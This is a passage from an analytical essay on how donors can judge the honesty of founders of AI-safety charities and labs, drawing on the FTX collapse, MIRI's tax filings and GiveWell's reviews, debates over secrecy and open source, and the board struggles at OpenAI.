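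Most of the right-hand column comes from insiders who testified under cooperation agreements and hoped for lighter sentences. The appeals court also had to read the evidence in the way most favourable to the prosecution. But some of the evidence doesn't rely on what those insiders said at trial. An Alameda engineer described a secretly recorded staff meeting at which Caroline Ellison, then the firm's chief executive, said that Bankman-Fried had decided to repay lenders with customers' money. She said this while the firm was collapsing, before prosecutors had charged anyone or offered anyone a deal.

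Almost everything that made supporters trust Bankman-Fried is in the left-hand column, and hardly any of it required him to give up much. He could pledge to give money away later without spending anything at the time, and driving a modest car benefited him. Ellison testified that the two of them had been given luxury cars and that he had exchanged them for a Corolla and a Honda because these were better for his image.

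The $160 million in grants was a small part of what Bankman-Fried controlled, even though a gift that large looks like a sacrifice. Alameda's assets exceeded its debts by more than $40 billion in late 2021. The grants were about 0.4 per cent of that, equivalent to a $400 gift from someone worth $100,000 on paper. Prosecutors also alleged that some of his charitable gifts came from customers' money. If so, those gifts cost him nothing unless the customers found out. Recipients could not tell whose money they were receiving, so they could not tell whether he was making a sacrifice.

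His earlier conduct is better evidence. He reportedly gave away about half his pay as a young trader, before he had a public image to protect. Even so, earning to give is an imperfect test of sincerity, because a greedy person would also take the best-paid job available and would differ only in not giving the money away.

### The warnings of 2018

Alameda's managers turned against Bankman-Fried within months of its founding. Naia Bouscal, then an engineer there, told TIME that the firm had no clear record of its trades and didn't know how much money it had. She said he treated the firm's own capital and its trading capital as "all one pool". Colleagues also believed he had agreed to hold 40 per cent of the company and then registered himself as its sole owner.

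In April 2018 four executives called Bankman-Fried to a meeting and offered to buy him out if he resigned as chief executive. In their planning document, they accused him of misreporting numbers and failing to tell investors about poor results, and wrote, "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain." He refused the offer the next day. The whole management team left, along with roughly half of the 30 staff.

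Mac Aulay and others took their concerns to at least three prominent people: MacAskill; Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who later ran the Future Fund; and Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety. TIME relied on emails and on four people with knowledge of these conversations. Its sources said some leaders treated the complaints as ordinary start-up quarrels or as one person's word against another's. In one email, a colleague complained that MacAskill had dismissed the complaints as "rumor". MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer detailed questions while an inquiry was under way, and Karnofsky did not respond.

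The Centre for Effective Altruism had a more formal chance to act, because Bankman-Fried sat on the board of its American branch. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* (2022) cites a person familiar with the discussions who said the Centre's trustees considered the allegations that year and took no action. (Bankman-Fried was an investor in Semafor.) One of TIME's sources said MacAskill helped conduct an internal investigation in 2019. Bankman-Fried left the board that year, and the Centre has not explained why.

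Bankman-Fried kept MacAskill's support. In 2022, when Elon Musk was buying Twitter, MacAskill texted him offering to introduce Bankman-Fried as a possible partner. When Musk asked whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill replied, "Very much so!"

It would be unfair to judge the movement's leaders as if they had been told about the fraud. Prosecutors date its start to 2019, after the warnings, and the people who gave the warnings say they knew of no specific crime and did not foresee anything on this scale. Large venture-capital firms with far more money at risk also trusted Bankman-Fried. But the leaders had heard from the managers who left, and nobody has shown that those firms had.

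How much the walkout should have raised supporters' suspicions depends partly on how often honest founders face one. The calculation here uses the 2 per cent starting figure for a deceptive founder, though a cryptocurrency trader in 2018 may have deserved a higher one. If 40 per cent of deceptive founders would at some point lose a whole management team that accused them of lying, against 2 per cent of honest founders, the likelihood ratio is 20 and the probability of deception rises to 29 per cent. If start-ups are so quarrelsome that 10 per cent of honest founders would lose a team this way, the ratio is 4 and the probability rises to only 7.5 per cent.

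The leaders who spoke of start-up squabbles were in effect using the second figure. That is a defensible guess for a row about strategy or personalities, but much less plausible for written accusations about false numbers, which somebody could have checked against the firm's accounts. Neither answer justified vouching for him without looking further, since even a 7.5 per cent chance of dishonesty is high for a man about to become one of the movement's largest donors.

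Several people complained, but they had worked together and left together, so their reports were not independent. However, one early employee told TIME that Bankman-Fried's standing in the movement discouraged people who hoped to work there from speaking against him. When speaking up could hurt people's job prospects, a few complaints may represent many people who kept quiet.

### What the later inquiry found

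Effective Ventures, the parent organisation of the Centre, hired the law firm Mintz in December 2022 to investigate its dealings with FTX. The firm found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud. Effective Ventures published a summary but not the full report.

That finding clears people of a charge that hardly anyone had made. TIME itself noted that nobody had alleged criminal behaviour by the movement's leaders. The finding doesn't answer the harder question of why they let a man whose former colleagues called him a liar become a public face of the movement. A fuller account of who received which warning, and what they did next, would have been more useful to other charities deciding how to handle such complaints.

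### Pretence, calculation or self-deception

Five days after the bankruptcy, the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper published messages Bankman-Fried had sent her. Piper had asked whether his talk about ethics was mostly a front. He agreed that a lot of it was, though not all, and described a game in which people say the right things so that everyone will like them. The exchange sounds like a confession from the cynic XiXiDu had imagined in 2010. Bankman-Fried said he had thought he was talking privately to a friend. In interviews that month, he said he had meant corporate image-making, such as green marketing, and that his concern about pandemics and malaria was real.

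The messages are weaker evidence than they seem. He wrote them after losing his company and his reputation, when he might well have preferred to look cynical rather than foolish. His later explanation is no more reliable, since by then he had good reason to repair the damage.

Ellison's testimony supports a different reading, that Bankman-Fried sincerely wanted to do good and thought this permitted almost anything. She told the jury that he called himself a utilitarian, someone who judges acts only by their consequences, and did not think rules against lying and stealing had a place in that view. He had also said he would flip a coin that might destroy the world if the other side would make it more than twice as good.

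He had said much the same in public. In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him whether he would keep playing a game with a 51 per cent chance of doubling the world's value and a 49 per cent chance of ending it. He broadly said yes. Each round multiplies the average outcome by 1.02, so ten rounds raise it by about 22 per cent, but the chance that anything survives them is 0.51 to the tenth power, or about 1 in 840. Someone who would accept that bet on everyone's behalf is dangerous to trust with other people's savings, even if his altruism is genuine.

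MacAskill and others objected that this was not what effective altruism taught. After the collapse, MacAskill wrote that the movement had for years stressed honesty and the limits set by ordinary morality, and that Bankman-Fried "must have thought he was above such considerations". In 2024 he doubted that Bankman-Fried had made any careful calculation. He drew on Eugene Soltes's book *Why They Do It*, according to which white-collar criminals mostly slide into their crimes without weighing costs and benefits. The poor state of the books supports this view, since someone deliberately risking customers' money for the good of the world would have wanted to know how much of it he had.

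Spencer Greenberg, a mathematician who had known Bankman-Fried and hosts the podcast on which MacAskill made this argument, thinks Bankman-Fried felt little guilt or empathy. Part of the evidence is a note in which Bankman-Fried told Ellison that "my empathy is fake, my feelings are fake". A lack of feeling would explain how he could commit the fraud and behave so calmly afterwards. It would not show what he wanted the money for, because a person can feel little for others and still be persuaded by argument that their welfare matters.

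Self-deception is the explanation closest to Bankman-Fried's own defence, although he doesn't use the word. He testified that he took no customer funds but made mistakes, the biggest being the lack of a risk-management team. He said he posted "Assets are fine" because he thought Alameda still had about $10 billion more than it owed. In October 2026 he was still calling the collapse a run on the bank.

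The documents make it hard to accept that Bankman-Fried was deceived about the facts. According to the testimony, he told Ellison to send a lender a balance sheet he knew to be false. FTX's general counsel, Can Sun, said Bankman-Fried asked him for legal justifications for the missing money and was "not surprised at all" to hear that the facts supported none. At sentencing, Kaplan said Bankman-Fried had known it was wrong, and found that he had repeatedly committed perjury. He could still have deceived himself about whether the lies were justified, or about how likely he was to win the bet. That sort of self-deception leaves no evidence comparable to a false balance sheet, and a trial is not designed to look for it.

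The evidence best fits a mixture of deceit and sincerity. Bankman-Fried lied knowingly about the money and managed his image with some care, but he probably also believed much of what he said about doing good. If so, he falls between the explanations of a founder's conduct offered in the 2010 debate. He may have had public aims, mixed with great ambition (Ellison recalled him giving himself a 5 per cent chance of becoming president), but deceived people about the means. Even a donor who had proved that his altruism was real would have been wrong to trust him.

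### Checks that did not depend on his motive

Comparing what FTX owed its customers with what it actually held for them would have exposed the fraud. An independent custodian holding the deposits would have made the theft difficult. FTX had auditors, which could reasonably reassure supporters. But the US Securities and Exchange Commission later charged one of them, Prager Metis, with failing to follow auditing standards and failing to understand the risk created by FTX's relationship with Alameda. The firm settled. Anyone relying on an audit needs to know whether the auditor examined the dealings between the founder's companies.

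The involvement of lawyers gave a similar false comfort, because a lawyer can draft a loan agreement without approving the source of the money. White reports in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried’s appeal* that Bankman-Fried wanted to tell the jury that FTX's lawyers had been involved in its arrangements. Judge Kaplan's questioning without the jury present revealed that, for most of these matters, Bankman-Fried had not given the lawyers the full facts or could not remember doing so.

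A board independent of Bankman-Fried would also have helped, because it could have ordered an examination of Alameda's account or removed him. Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, testified that he often objected to the spending on property and celebrity endorsements, but nothing happened because Bankman-Fried controlled both companies.

A charity that only received Bankman-Fried's money could not have made any of these checks; it could not, for example, have demanded to see FTX's ledger. But its trustees could have asked the people who left Alameda for their documents, obtained a written answer from him, and refused to lend him their reputation until they had both. They could also have avoided spending money they might have to return.

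Anthropic took another approach to a doubtful backer. In a 2024 interview, Dario Amodei said he had seen enough warning signs to sell Bankman-Fried only non-voting shares and keep him off the board. Amodei was speaking after the collapse, when having had doubts reflected well on him, and he admitted that the truth was far worse than he had imagined. But the restriction worked without requiring him to know how bad it was. When FTX failed, Anthropic had a disgraced shareholder, but control of the company did not change.

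After US prosecutors charged another cryptocurrency donor in 2020, the Centre announced that it would check all its donors and have an outside firm research those who gave more than $20,000 a year. Two years later it took $13.9 million from the Future Fund. Outside researchers are good at finding lawsuits and criminal records, and Bankman-Fried had none that mattered. People the Centre knew well already had the damaging information, so a policy for finding information could do little unless it also made someone responsible for acting on a complaint about a friend.

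The changes after 2022 went further. Effective Ventures agreed to pay FTX's bankruptcy estate about $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX in 2022. MacAskill and Beckstead left its boards. Effective Ventures then began splitting up, so that the Centre, 80,000 Hours and its other projects would become separate organisations with their own boards. A small group within the movement also studied how its organisations handle conflicts of interest, board appointments and whistleblowing, and published non-binding recommendations.

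Separate boards should make it harder for one person's friendship with a donor to affect how several charities treat that donor, but they do less to limit the influence of large donations. Trustees who depend on one person for much of next year's budget will find reasons to doubt that person's accusers. A former colleague of MacAskill's suggested this when he told TIME that nobody would have given Bankman-Fried another chance if he had not been so rich.

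## What accounts, research and secrecy reveal

The charities that took Bankman-Fried's money had no right to see his exchange's ledger. Donors to an American charity are better placed, because most sizeable charities must file a detailed public tax return, Form 990, each year. ProPublica's free web page *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* has figures for MIRI going back to 2010.

An officer signs the form under penalty of perjury. It gives the charity's income and spending, and how many of its directors are independent. It also lists by name the pay of every officer and director, and of the five best-paid other employees who earn more than $100,000.

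The dullest pages are the most useful for catching a dishonest founder, because there the charity must say whether it lent money to insiders, gave them grants or did business with them above certain thresholds. Insiders include the founder, officers, large donors, their relatives and companies they control. The charity must also say whether it paid any insider more than their goods or work were worth, and whether it discovered a significant diversion of its assets. A founder who hires a brother's firm at twice the normal price must therefore disclose the deal or lie to the tax authorities.

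### Reinhart's examination of the Singularity Institute

Brandon Reinhart, a LessWrong reader who was thinking of donating, went through the Institute's filings for 2002 to 2009 and published the results as *SIAI—An Examination* (2011). His only connection with the Institute was an earlier pledge, enough to send one person to its rationality camp. He turned out to be wrong about three things he had expected: that the Institute lost money, lived on many small gifts and paid Yudkowsky about $70,000.

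The Institute had run a surplus in every year except 2008. It depended heavily on a few rich people, three of whom gave $323,000 in 2007, including $125,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. Officers' pay had jumped in 2006 but then fallen steadily while donations grew, the opposite of what one would expect if a founder were exploiting the charity for money.

Yudkowsky's reported pay for 2009 was $95,550. He explained that the payroll company had paid his January 2010 salary on the last day of December, so 2009 included thirteen payments. This fits the figures, since $95,550 is exactly thirteen payments of $7,350, which makes a normal year's pay $88,200. It would also leave eleven payments for 2010, or $80,850, close to the figure of about $80,000 that the Institute gave GiveWell.

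Reinhart also found a sum in the 2004 form that was wrong by less than five dollars, and a $70,179 gap between the balances at the end of 2005 and the start of 2006. He traced the gap to programme costs that the Institute had probably left out of one part of the form, and later filings showed the expected amounts. Someone looking for fraud could have made all three oddities look sinister. Another commenter did something similar with the 2009 filing, guessing with no evidence from it that Yudkowsky had "probably" also pocketed a good part of an $83,934 project budget.

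The fourth irregularity was a theft. The Institute reported losing $118,803 in 2009, about 22 per cent of that year's budget. It later identified two former employees as the thieves and won judgments ordering them to repay the money, but by 2012 it had recovered only a few thousand dollars. After the theft, directors got online access to the bank accounts and began reviewing transactions every month.

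The theft is evidence of weak controls, not of a dishonest founder, since he was running the organisation that lost the money. One commenter pointed out that stealing code is not much harder than stealing from a bank account. Another was at least 95 per cent confident that the Institute guarded its code far more strictly than its cash, but had no connection with the Institute and relied partly on an old document about how its programmers should behave.

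### GiveWell's two assessments

Holden Karnofsky, who was then running GiveWell, interviewed the Institute's staff in 2011. They told him that Thiel had given $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 raised over the previous year, which is between a third and a half. When Karnofsky asked whether more money would let them do more, they said they had no immediate plans for extra funds, although a project to build safe AI might one day cost several million dollars a year. People who exaggerate a danger to raise money would normally have a use for it ready, and this answer could have lost the Institute a donation, so it is some evidence of honesty.

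Karnofsky was more worried about ability. He saw no patents or commercial products, and the Institute's publications were in philosophy, which he thought might not be relevant. The staff replied that publishing anything generally useful for building AI could help someone else build a dangerous one. Karnofsky suggested that people with rare insight into AI ought to be able to prove it in some harmless area, such as translation or speech recognition. This is a good test for an organisation that says it can't show its main work, because it can demonstrate ability while keeping that work secret. The staff weren't persuaded, and a small charity could reasonably object that building a translation program would take all its time.

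A year later, Karnofsky (2012) explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend the charity. He thought its central plan was dangerous even if everyone involved meant well. Suppose the Institute built an all-powerful AI with goals it believed it had proved safe, and a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the proof. He still put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He preferred AI that works like a route planner, which displays its best answer and leaves the user to act on it.

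He complained that the organisation argued poorly, had few impressive endorsements and had passed up chances to test itself. Its staff seemed to believe they were unusually rational, though they had few achievements to support this, and they spent most of their time on things other than AI research. He also thought a theft of that size should not have happened in such a small organisation, and he had seen no satisfactory public account of it.

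Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's director, read a draft and agreed that many of the complaints were correct, especially those about past competence. In its fuller reply, the Institute said that a research team would cost at least a few million dollars a year, so it had first spent its time attracting supporters and talented people. It disputed the technical argument, saying that an AI that only gives advice also has hidden dangers and that somebody would soon turn it into one that acts.

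None of Karnofsky's criticisms alleged malice. He credited many of the people at the Institute with a "sincere wish" to help the world as much as possible, but still advised donors not to give to it. If his criticisms point to any of the less flattering explanations of a founder's conduct, it is self-deception. He thought the Institute tended to attribute disagreement to its critics' inferior rationality, a habit that keeps a mistaken founder from discovering the error.

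### MIRI's accounts since then

The organisation is now more than ten times as large. MIRI's *Form 990* (2025) shows that it spent $6.5 million in 2024 and took in only $1.5 million. It made up the difference from reserves, which fell from $19.7 million to $15.2 million. MIRI had received large gifts in 2020 and 2021, and by the end of 2024 it had not run a formal fundraiser for five years, according to MIRI (2024). This counts against the theory that it warns of extinction to raise money, though a charity with full reserves has less reason to ask.

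Officers, directors and key employees received $1.17 million in 2024, or 18 per cent of spending. At METR, a charity that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, the share was 13.6 per cent, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. The gap means little, since one charity may count more of its staff as executives. A donor learns more by finding the founder's pay in the pay table and asking how the board set it. A charity has to say on the form whether independent people approved the chief executive's pay after comparing it with pay elsewhere.

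MIRI also reported that 66 per cent of its support over five years came from the public, twice the one-third needed to pass the tax authorities' main test of public support. This figure is less reassuring than it sounds. A charity counts each donor's gifts towards the public share only up to 2 per cent of total support, which for MIRI was about $361,000, but the cap doesn't apply to gifts that come through another publicly supported charity, even if one rich person supplied the money. The charity also leaves "unusual grants" out of the calculation. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* web page is a better guide because it lists everyone who has given at least $500,000. Two of the six donors listed are anonymous cryptocurrency investors, one of whom gave in 2026. Outsiders can't check whether an anonymous donor has ties to the people in charge.

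Comparing a charity's spending with its plans can reveal drift. At the end of 2024 MIRI projected that it would spend $5.6 million that year, but its filing shows about 16 per cent more. There may be a mundane explanation, but a donor should ask for it. The change in what the money paid for was larger. MIRI had announced that it had scaled back its technical research ambitions and was hiring people to write for the public and work on policy. According to MIRI's *Financial Statements* for 2025, research then fell from half of all spending to 23 per cent, while outreach more than doubled to $3.8 million. Advertising rose from $250 to $350,309. A donor who gave to fund mathematics may be unhappy about this shift, but it matched what MIRI had said it would do.

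For anyone worried about power, the most interesting line in MIRI's 2024 filing is its stated charitable purpose, which includes, "as necessary", implementing a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane and stable goals. This looks like a leftover from the Singularity Institute's early ambitions, and the research MIRI lists for that year includes work on verifying international agreements on AI. But a purpose clause limits what a charity may do with its money, and this one is broad enough that if MIRI went back to trying to build such a machine, donors could not complain that it had broken its stated purpose.

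### What clean accounts rule out

| What the donor checks | Who might get caught | Who would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Loans, grants and contracts involving insiders | A founder who pays relatives or a private company | A founder who wants nothing money can buy |
| Pay of named officers | A founder who is living well off donations | A founder on a modest salary |
| Bank records and audited accounts | An embezzler | A founder who spends every dollar on the declared purpose, for private reasons |
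| Large donors | A charity that secretly serves its main funder | A founder whose funders share the same hidden aim, or suspect nothing |
| Spending and published research, compared with plans | An idle founder, or one who has changed direction quietly | A hard-working founder who keeps the important results back |

An inspection can also miss the people in the middle column. The auditors who approved MIRI's 2025 accounts included the standard warning that fraud is harder to detect than error, because it can involve forgery, collusion or somebody overriding the internal controls. A founder is usually best able to override them. The auditors examined a sample of the evidence and gave no opinion on how well the controls work.

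Suppose that, of the 2 per cent of founders who are deceptive, half want money and half want power. Over several years, half of those who want money leave something suspicious in the accounts. So do 5 per cent of those who want power and 5 per cent of sincere founders, through honest mistakes like the Institute's. If a donor then finds clean accounts, the chance that the founder is after money falls from 1 per cent to about 0.5, which makes the inspection worth an evening. The chance that the founder is after power, as the "Dr Evil" hypothesis supposes, stays at about 1 per cent.

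Published research has a similar weakness. In the December 2010 thread on LessWrong, a commenter complained that the Institute's plan for choosing an AI's goals had produced two papers in six years. Defenders replied that the Institute was tiny and that Yudkowsky had spent nearly four of those years writing about rationality. Such a thin record suggests slow progress or shifting priorities rather than a plot, since a patient plotter would take care to publish regularly.

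### Whether to assume the worst of a closed charity

In August 2010 another critic on LessWrong argued that donors should assume the worst of any charity that isn't open and accountable. The critic credited the idea to a guest post about charitable giving by Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. The critic did not think Yudkowsky was knowingly running a scam, but thought that unconscious motives might lead him to behave as if he were. The remedy was to put the money in a fund for some more open organisation that might appear later, and to press the Institute to publish a list of its mistakes, as GiveWell did. (In 2014 the critic added that MIRI had changed a great deal and that the criticisms no longer applied.)

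When a charity keeps its work closed, "assume the worst" is better as a rule for giving than as a belief about the founder. If 90 per cent of deceptive founders keep their work closed, but so do 60 per cent of sincere ones, learning that a charity is closed raises the chance of deception only from 2 to about 3 per cent. A donor can still refuse to give, because a charity that wants money has a duty to let donors check its work, and the refusal gives it a reason to open up.

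How much a charity's secrecy should count against it depends on what it keeps secret. Salaries, board minutes and an account of how two employees stole $118,803 wouldn't help anyone build a dangerous AI. A sincere founder has little reason to hide such things, apart from embarrassment or legal advice, so hiding them is a bad sign. Withholding research is harder to interpret. If some results would help careless people build a powerful AI, a sincere founder would withhold them, and so would a founder who wanted to build it first. The claim of danger also conveniently excuses a lack of results that might have a simpler cause.

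One compromise is to let a few trusted people study the secret work in a controlled place, without letting them take a copy. The commenter who proposed this in 2010 warned that merely revealing that a nearly finished AI exists would attract spies and thieves. But confidential reviewers could at least tell donors whether the secret work exists and whether it is as dangerous as the founder says. Some large developers have since given outside evaluators roughly this kind of access. Such a review works only if the founder doesn't choose the reviewers and can't rewrite their conclusions.

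### The dispute over open source

Some commenters wanted full publication. In the December thread, one argued that shared code would keep any single group from getting far ahead.

An opponent answered with four conditions, all of which would have to hold before openness could prevent a bad organisation from gaining a lasting advantage:

| Condition | Commenter's probability |
|---|---|
| AI never reaches a point where it suddenly improves itself enormously | 0.4 |
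| Everyone has to share, so nobody can take the public code and add secret improvements | 0.2 |
| Competing AIs stay in a stable balance of power at every stage | 0.05 |
| Nobody can make an AI more powerful by making its goals less stable | 0.5 |

If the four conditions are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.002, or one in 500. They probably aren't independent, because a balance that is stable at every stage almost requires that no AI makes a sudden leap. If the third condition guarantees the first, the chance rises to 0.005. It can't exceed 0.05 in any case, because that is the probability of the least likely condition.

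The advocate of open code agreed that some organisations would keep secrets, and so that the second condition would not hold, but still expected openness to produce a more even balance than secrecy would. That is a fair answer, because openness could fall well short of the reliable safeguard that the four conditions describe and still be better than secrecy.

The advocate also argued that if an open project turned unethical, people could copy its code and run an honest version. An opponent answered that having your own copy wouldn't protect you from someone else's harmful AI. The opponent also thought that the advocate had cause and effect backwards, and that open projects behave well because organisations that intend to abuse people don't publish their code. The advocate accepted neither point. The developers of a free office program had recently copied its code and left to create LibreOffice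 when they began to distrust its new owner, Oracle. The advocate also thought that only people with a good AI of their own could anticipate attacks by a harmful one and build defences.

A commenter on Reinhart's examination put secrecy and publication side by side, using numbers that he admitted were exaggerated for effect. He gave the Institute a 10 per cent chance of building the first superhuman AI if it worked in secret, and less than 1 per cent if it published its designs. Its AI would have a 20 per cent chance of being safe, and anyone else's less than 1 per cent. Taking 1 per cent wherever he wrote "less than", the chance that the first such AI is safe comes to:

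secret: 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 2.9%

published: 0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 1.2%

Secrecy comes out ahead only because he assumed that publishing would not make anyone else's AI safer. If other groups learned enough from the Institute's designs to raise their chance from 1 to 3 per cent, the second line would come to 3.2 per cent and publishing would be better. He also assumed that the Institute would be much more careful than everyone else, but a donor who doubts the founder is trying to find out whether that is true.

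John Salvatier, another LessWrong reader, wondered whether the Institute could publish its work on an AI's goals but withhold the methods that would make the AI powerful. Critics doubted that anyone could separate the two cleanly. If a founder can separate them, the choice of what to withhold is evidence of the founder's motives. The goals determine whom the AI would serve, so a founder who planned to be the beneficiary would have more reason to hide the goals than the methods.

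## Who inside the organisation can overrule the founder

A donor who finds something wrong in a charity's accounts can stop giving, but only someone with control rights can overrule the founder. The founding documents show who has those rights. They include the certificate or articles of incorporation, the bylaws, and any trust deed or shareholders' agreement.

A donor should look first for who appoints and removes directors, because directors normally hire and dismiss the chief executive. The founder may be able to replace every director listed on the charity's website, however distinguished they are. The governing documents should also show how many votes a removal needs, who fills a vacant seat, who breaks a tie and who can amend the rules. A founder who can amend the rules without anyone else's agreement can undo every other protection in them. Changing the organisation's purpose usually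 takes a formal vote, but a founder might never need to change a purpose clause as broad as MIRI's.

Some of a founder's power isn't written down in any document. If the founder goes, the largest donors, who may know only the founder, may stop giving, and the staff may leave too. One person may hold the passwords to the bank account, or to the computers that store a valuable model. Directors rely heavily on papers written by the chief executive's office. A donor can ask whether the directors ever meet staff without the founder in the room, and whether they can hire their own lawyer or accountant without the founder's approval.

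### Four ways of arranging control

In many American charities the directors choose their own successors. The founder picks the first board, usually from friends and supporters, and these directors tend to pick people like themselves. The founder may then keep a friendly board for decades without appointing another director.

In a membership body, the members elect the directors, so a founder can lose control to voters who owe the founder nothing. This works if many members vote and anyone can stand. It failed at the National Rifle Association, where few members voted for the 76-seat board and a nominating committee chose most of the candidates. Wayne LaPierre ran the organisation for more than thirty years, and in 2024 a New York jury found, in a case brought by the state's attorney general, that he had misspent millions of dollars of its money. A small AI-safety charity that created voting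 members would probably recruit many of them from the founder's admirers.

A charity can also control a company by choosing its directors. In the 2024 interview *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*, Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law at UCLA, gives the example of a charity that owns a spaghetti factory. The factory pays its taxes and passes the rest of its profit to the charity. This arrangement is simple when the charity owns the whole factory, but much harder when outside investors have put in far more money than the charity has.

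The directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people whom the company affects. In Delaware, where most large American companies register, only shareholders can sue if the directors fail to do this. They need 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Lovely (2025) reports in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* that legal scholars found no case in which a court had held a Delaware public benefit corporation liable for neglecting its mission.

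| Form | Who chooses the directors | Who can change the purpose | How a founder can keep control anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder-chosen board | The founder at first, then the directors | The directors, within charity law | Fills the board with friends |
| Membership body | The members | Usually the members | Controls the nominations or recruits friendly members |
| Charity that controls a company | The charity's directors choose the company's | The charity's directors, within charity law | Runs the company, which has the money and the staff |
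| Public benefit corporation | The shareholders | The directors and shareholders together | Keeps a majority of the votes |

### How loyal directors weaken a board

A founder doesn't need a majority of friends on the board to be fairly safe. Suppose that a board has five directors, that dismissing the founder takes three votes, and that the evidence is bad enough for each director to vote for dismissal with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The chance that at least three do so is:

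10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68

There are 10 ways to pick the three directors who vote for dismissal, and 5 ways to pick four. If two directors will always back the founder, the other three must all vote for dismissal, and the chance of dismissal falls to 0.6³, or 22 per cent. Two loyal directors can't win a vote on their own, but here they cut the founder's risk of dismissal by about two thirds.

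Keeping the directors ignorant works about as well. If the founder hides enough evidence to halve each director's probability of voting for dismissal to 0.3, the chance of dismissal is 16 per cent, even if no director is loyal to the founder.

| Board | Well informed (0.6), none loyal | Well informed, two loyal | Poorly informed (0.3), none loyal | Poorly informed, two loyal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
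| Five directors, three votes needed | 68% | 22% | 16% | 3% |
| Nine directors, five votes needed | 73% | 42% | 10% | 3% |

A larger board is a good defence against a couple of directors who are loyal to the founder, but it doesn't help if the directors don't know what is going on. When directors are poorly informed and none is loyal to the founder, a board of nine is less likely to act than a board of five.

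Real directors don't vote independently, because they talk to one another and often follow a respected chair. A donor also shouldn't want dismissal to be easy in every case. Suppose the founder has done nothing wrong, and none of the five directors is loyal to the founder. If each has a 10 per cent chance of being misled into voting for dismissal, and they vote independently, the board dismisses the founder less than 1 per cent of the time. So a board of independent, well-informed directors is fairly safe for an honest founder as well.

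A dismissal also has to last. If a dismissed founder has an even chance of forcing their way back, perhaps by threatening to take the staff, the 68 per cent falls to 34 per cent.

### OpenAI's charity and its company

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a charity, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as its first co-chairs. According to Chan Loui, its legal purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology, and it promised in its certificate that the results would benefit the public.

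In March 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said it expected less of the benefit to come from the money than from the partnership, which would let it help shape OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy deserves credit for disclosing these ties, but the disclosure didn't make its decision more independent.

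*OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, an essay from soon after Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, described the grant as the purchase of a board seat. It noted that the grant was larger than Open Philanthropy's recent grants to MIRI and three other safety groups combined. It argued that a strong second laboratory would push DeepMind, then the clear leader, into a race, and that both would skimp on safety. The essay complained that good people had made a problem worse by spending money on it, but it did not question anyone's sincerity.

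By 2019 OpenAI had raised about $130 million in donations towards a goal of $1 billion. Its leaders decided that donations would never be enough, so they set up a company under the charity's control. The company capped what investors could earn, at 100 times their stake in the first round, and warned them to think of an investment "in the spirit of a donation". Its operating agreement put the duty to the mission above any obligation to make a profit. Chan Loui and her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, both thought this was a reasonable way to pay for very expensive research.

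The charity kept its legal power over the company but little else. Its employees moved to the company and had a financial stake in its success. The charity reported about $19 million in assets for 2022, while investors valued the company at $157 billion in 2024, more than 8,000 times as much. A few part-time directors with hardly any staff of their own were supposed to control the company.

### Altman's removal and return

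In November 2023 the charity's board had six members, including Altman, by then chief executive, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and a co-founder. A majority was four, so if Brockman would not vote against Altman, overruling him required the votes of all four other members. If each had a 0.6 probability of voting against Altman, independently of the others, the chance of all four doing so was 13 per cent.

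On 17 November Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They gave no examples. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. About 90 per cent of the staff threatened to leave, including Sutskever, who had changed his mind. Within five days Altman was chief executive again. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed with two new directors.

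OpenAI's lawyers later told California's attorney general that there was "zero support" for the idea that staff had backed Altman for the money. A former employee who had signed the staff letter told Lovely that this was a lie. The former employee said that staff had millions of dollars at stake in an upcoming sale of shares to investors, and that many didn't really trust Altman but thought the company would die if they didn't sign. One anonymous person can't speak for some 700, and others surely signed because they admired him. But staff would sign such a letter out of loyalty, greed or fear, so the number of signatures is good evidence of a founder's power but weak evidence of their character.

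The accounts of Altman's candour come from people in very different positions, and only some of them count as findings.

| Claim | Who made it | How well established it is |
|---|---|---|
| Altman was not consistently candid with the board | The directors who dismissed him, 2023 | Their stated reason, published without evidence |
| Directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter; Altman did not tell them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund; he gave them inaccurate accounts of safety procedures | Toner, in a 2024 podcast | Allegations by a participant; Altman did legally own the fund, which OpenAI called a temporary arrangement that brought him no financial interest |
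| Altman showed a consistent pattern of lying | Sutskever, in a memo to fellow directors | Sutskever confirmed under oath in 2025 that he wrote it, and that much of the material came from another executive, Mira Murati |
| Trust between Altman and the board had broken down, but his conduct did not require his removal | WilmerHale, a law firm that OpenAI hired to investigate, 2024 | The finding of a private inquiry, of which OpenAI published only a summary |

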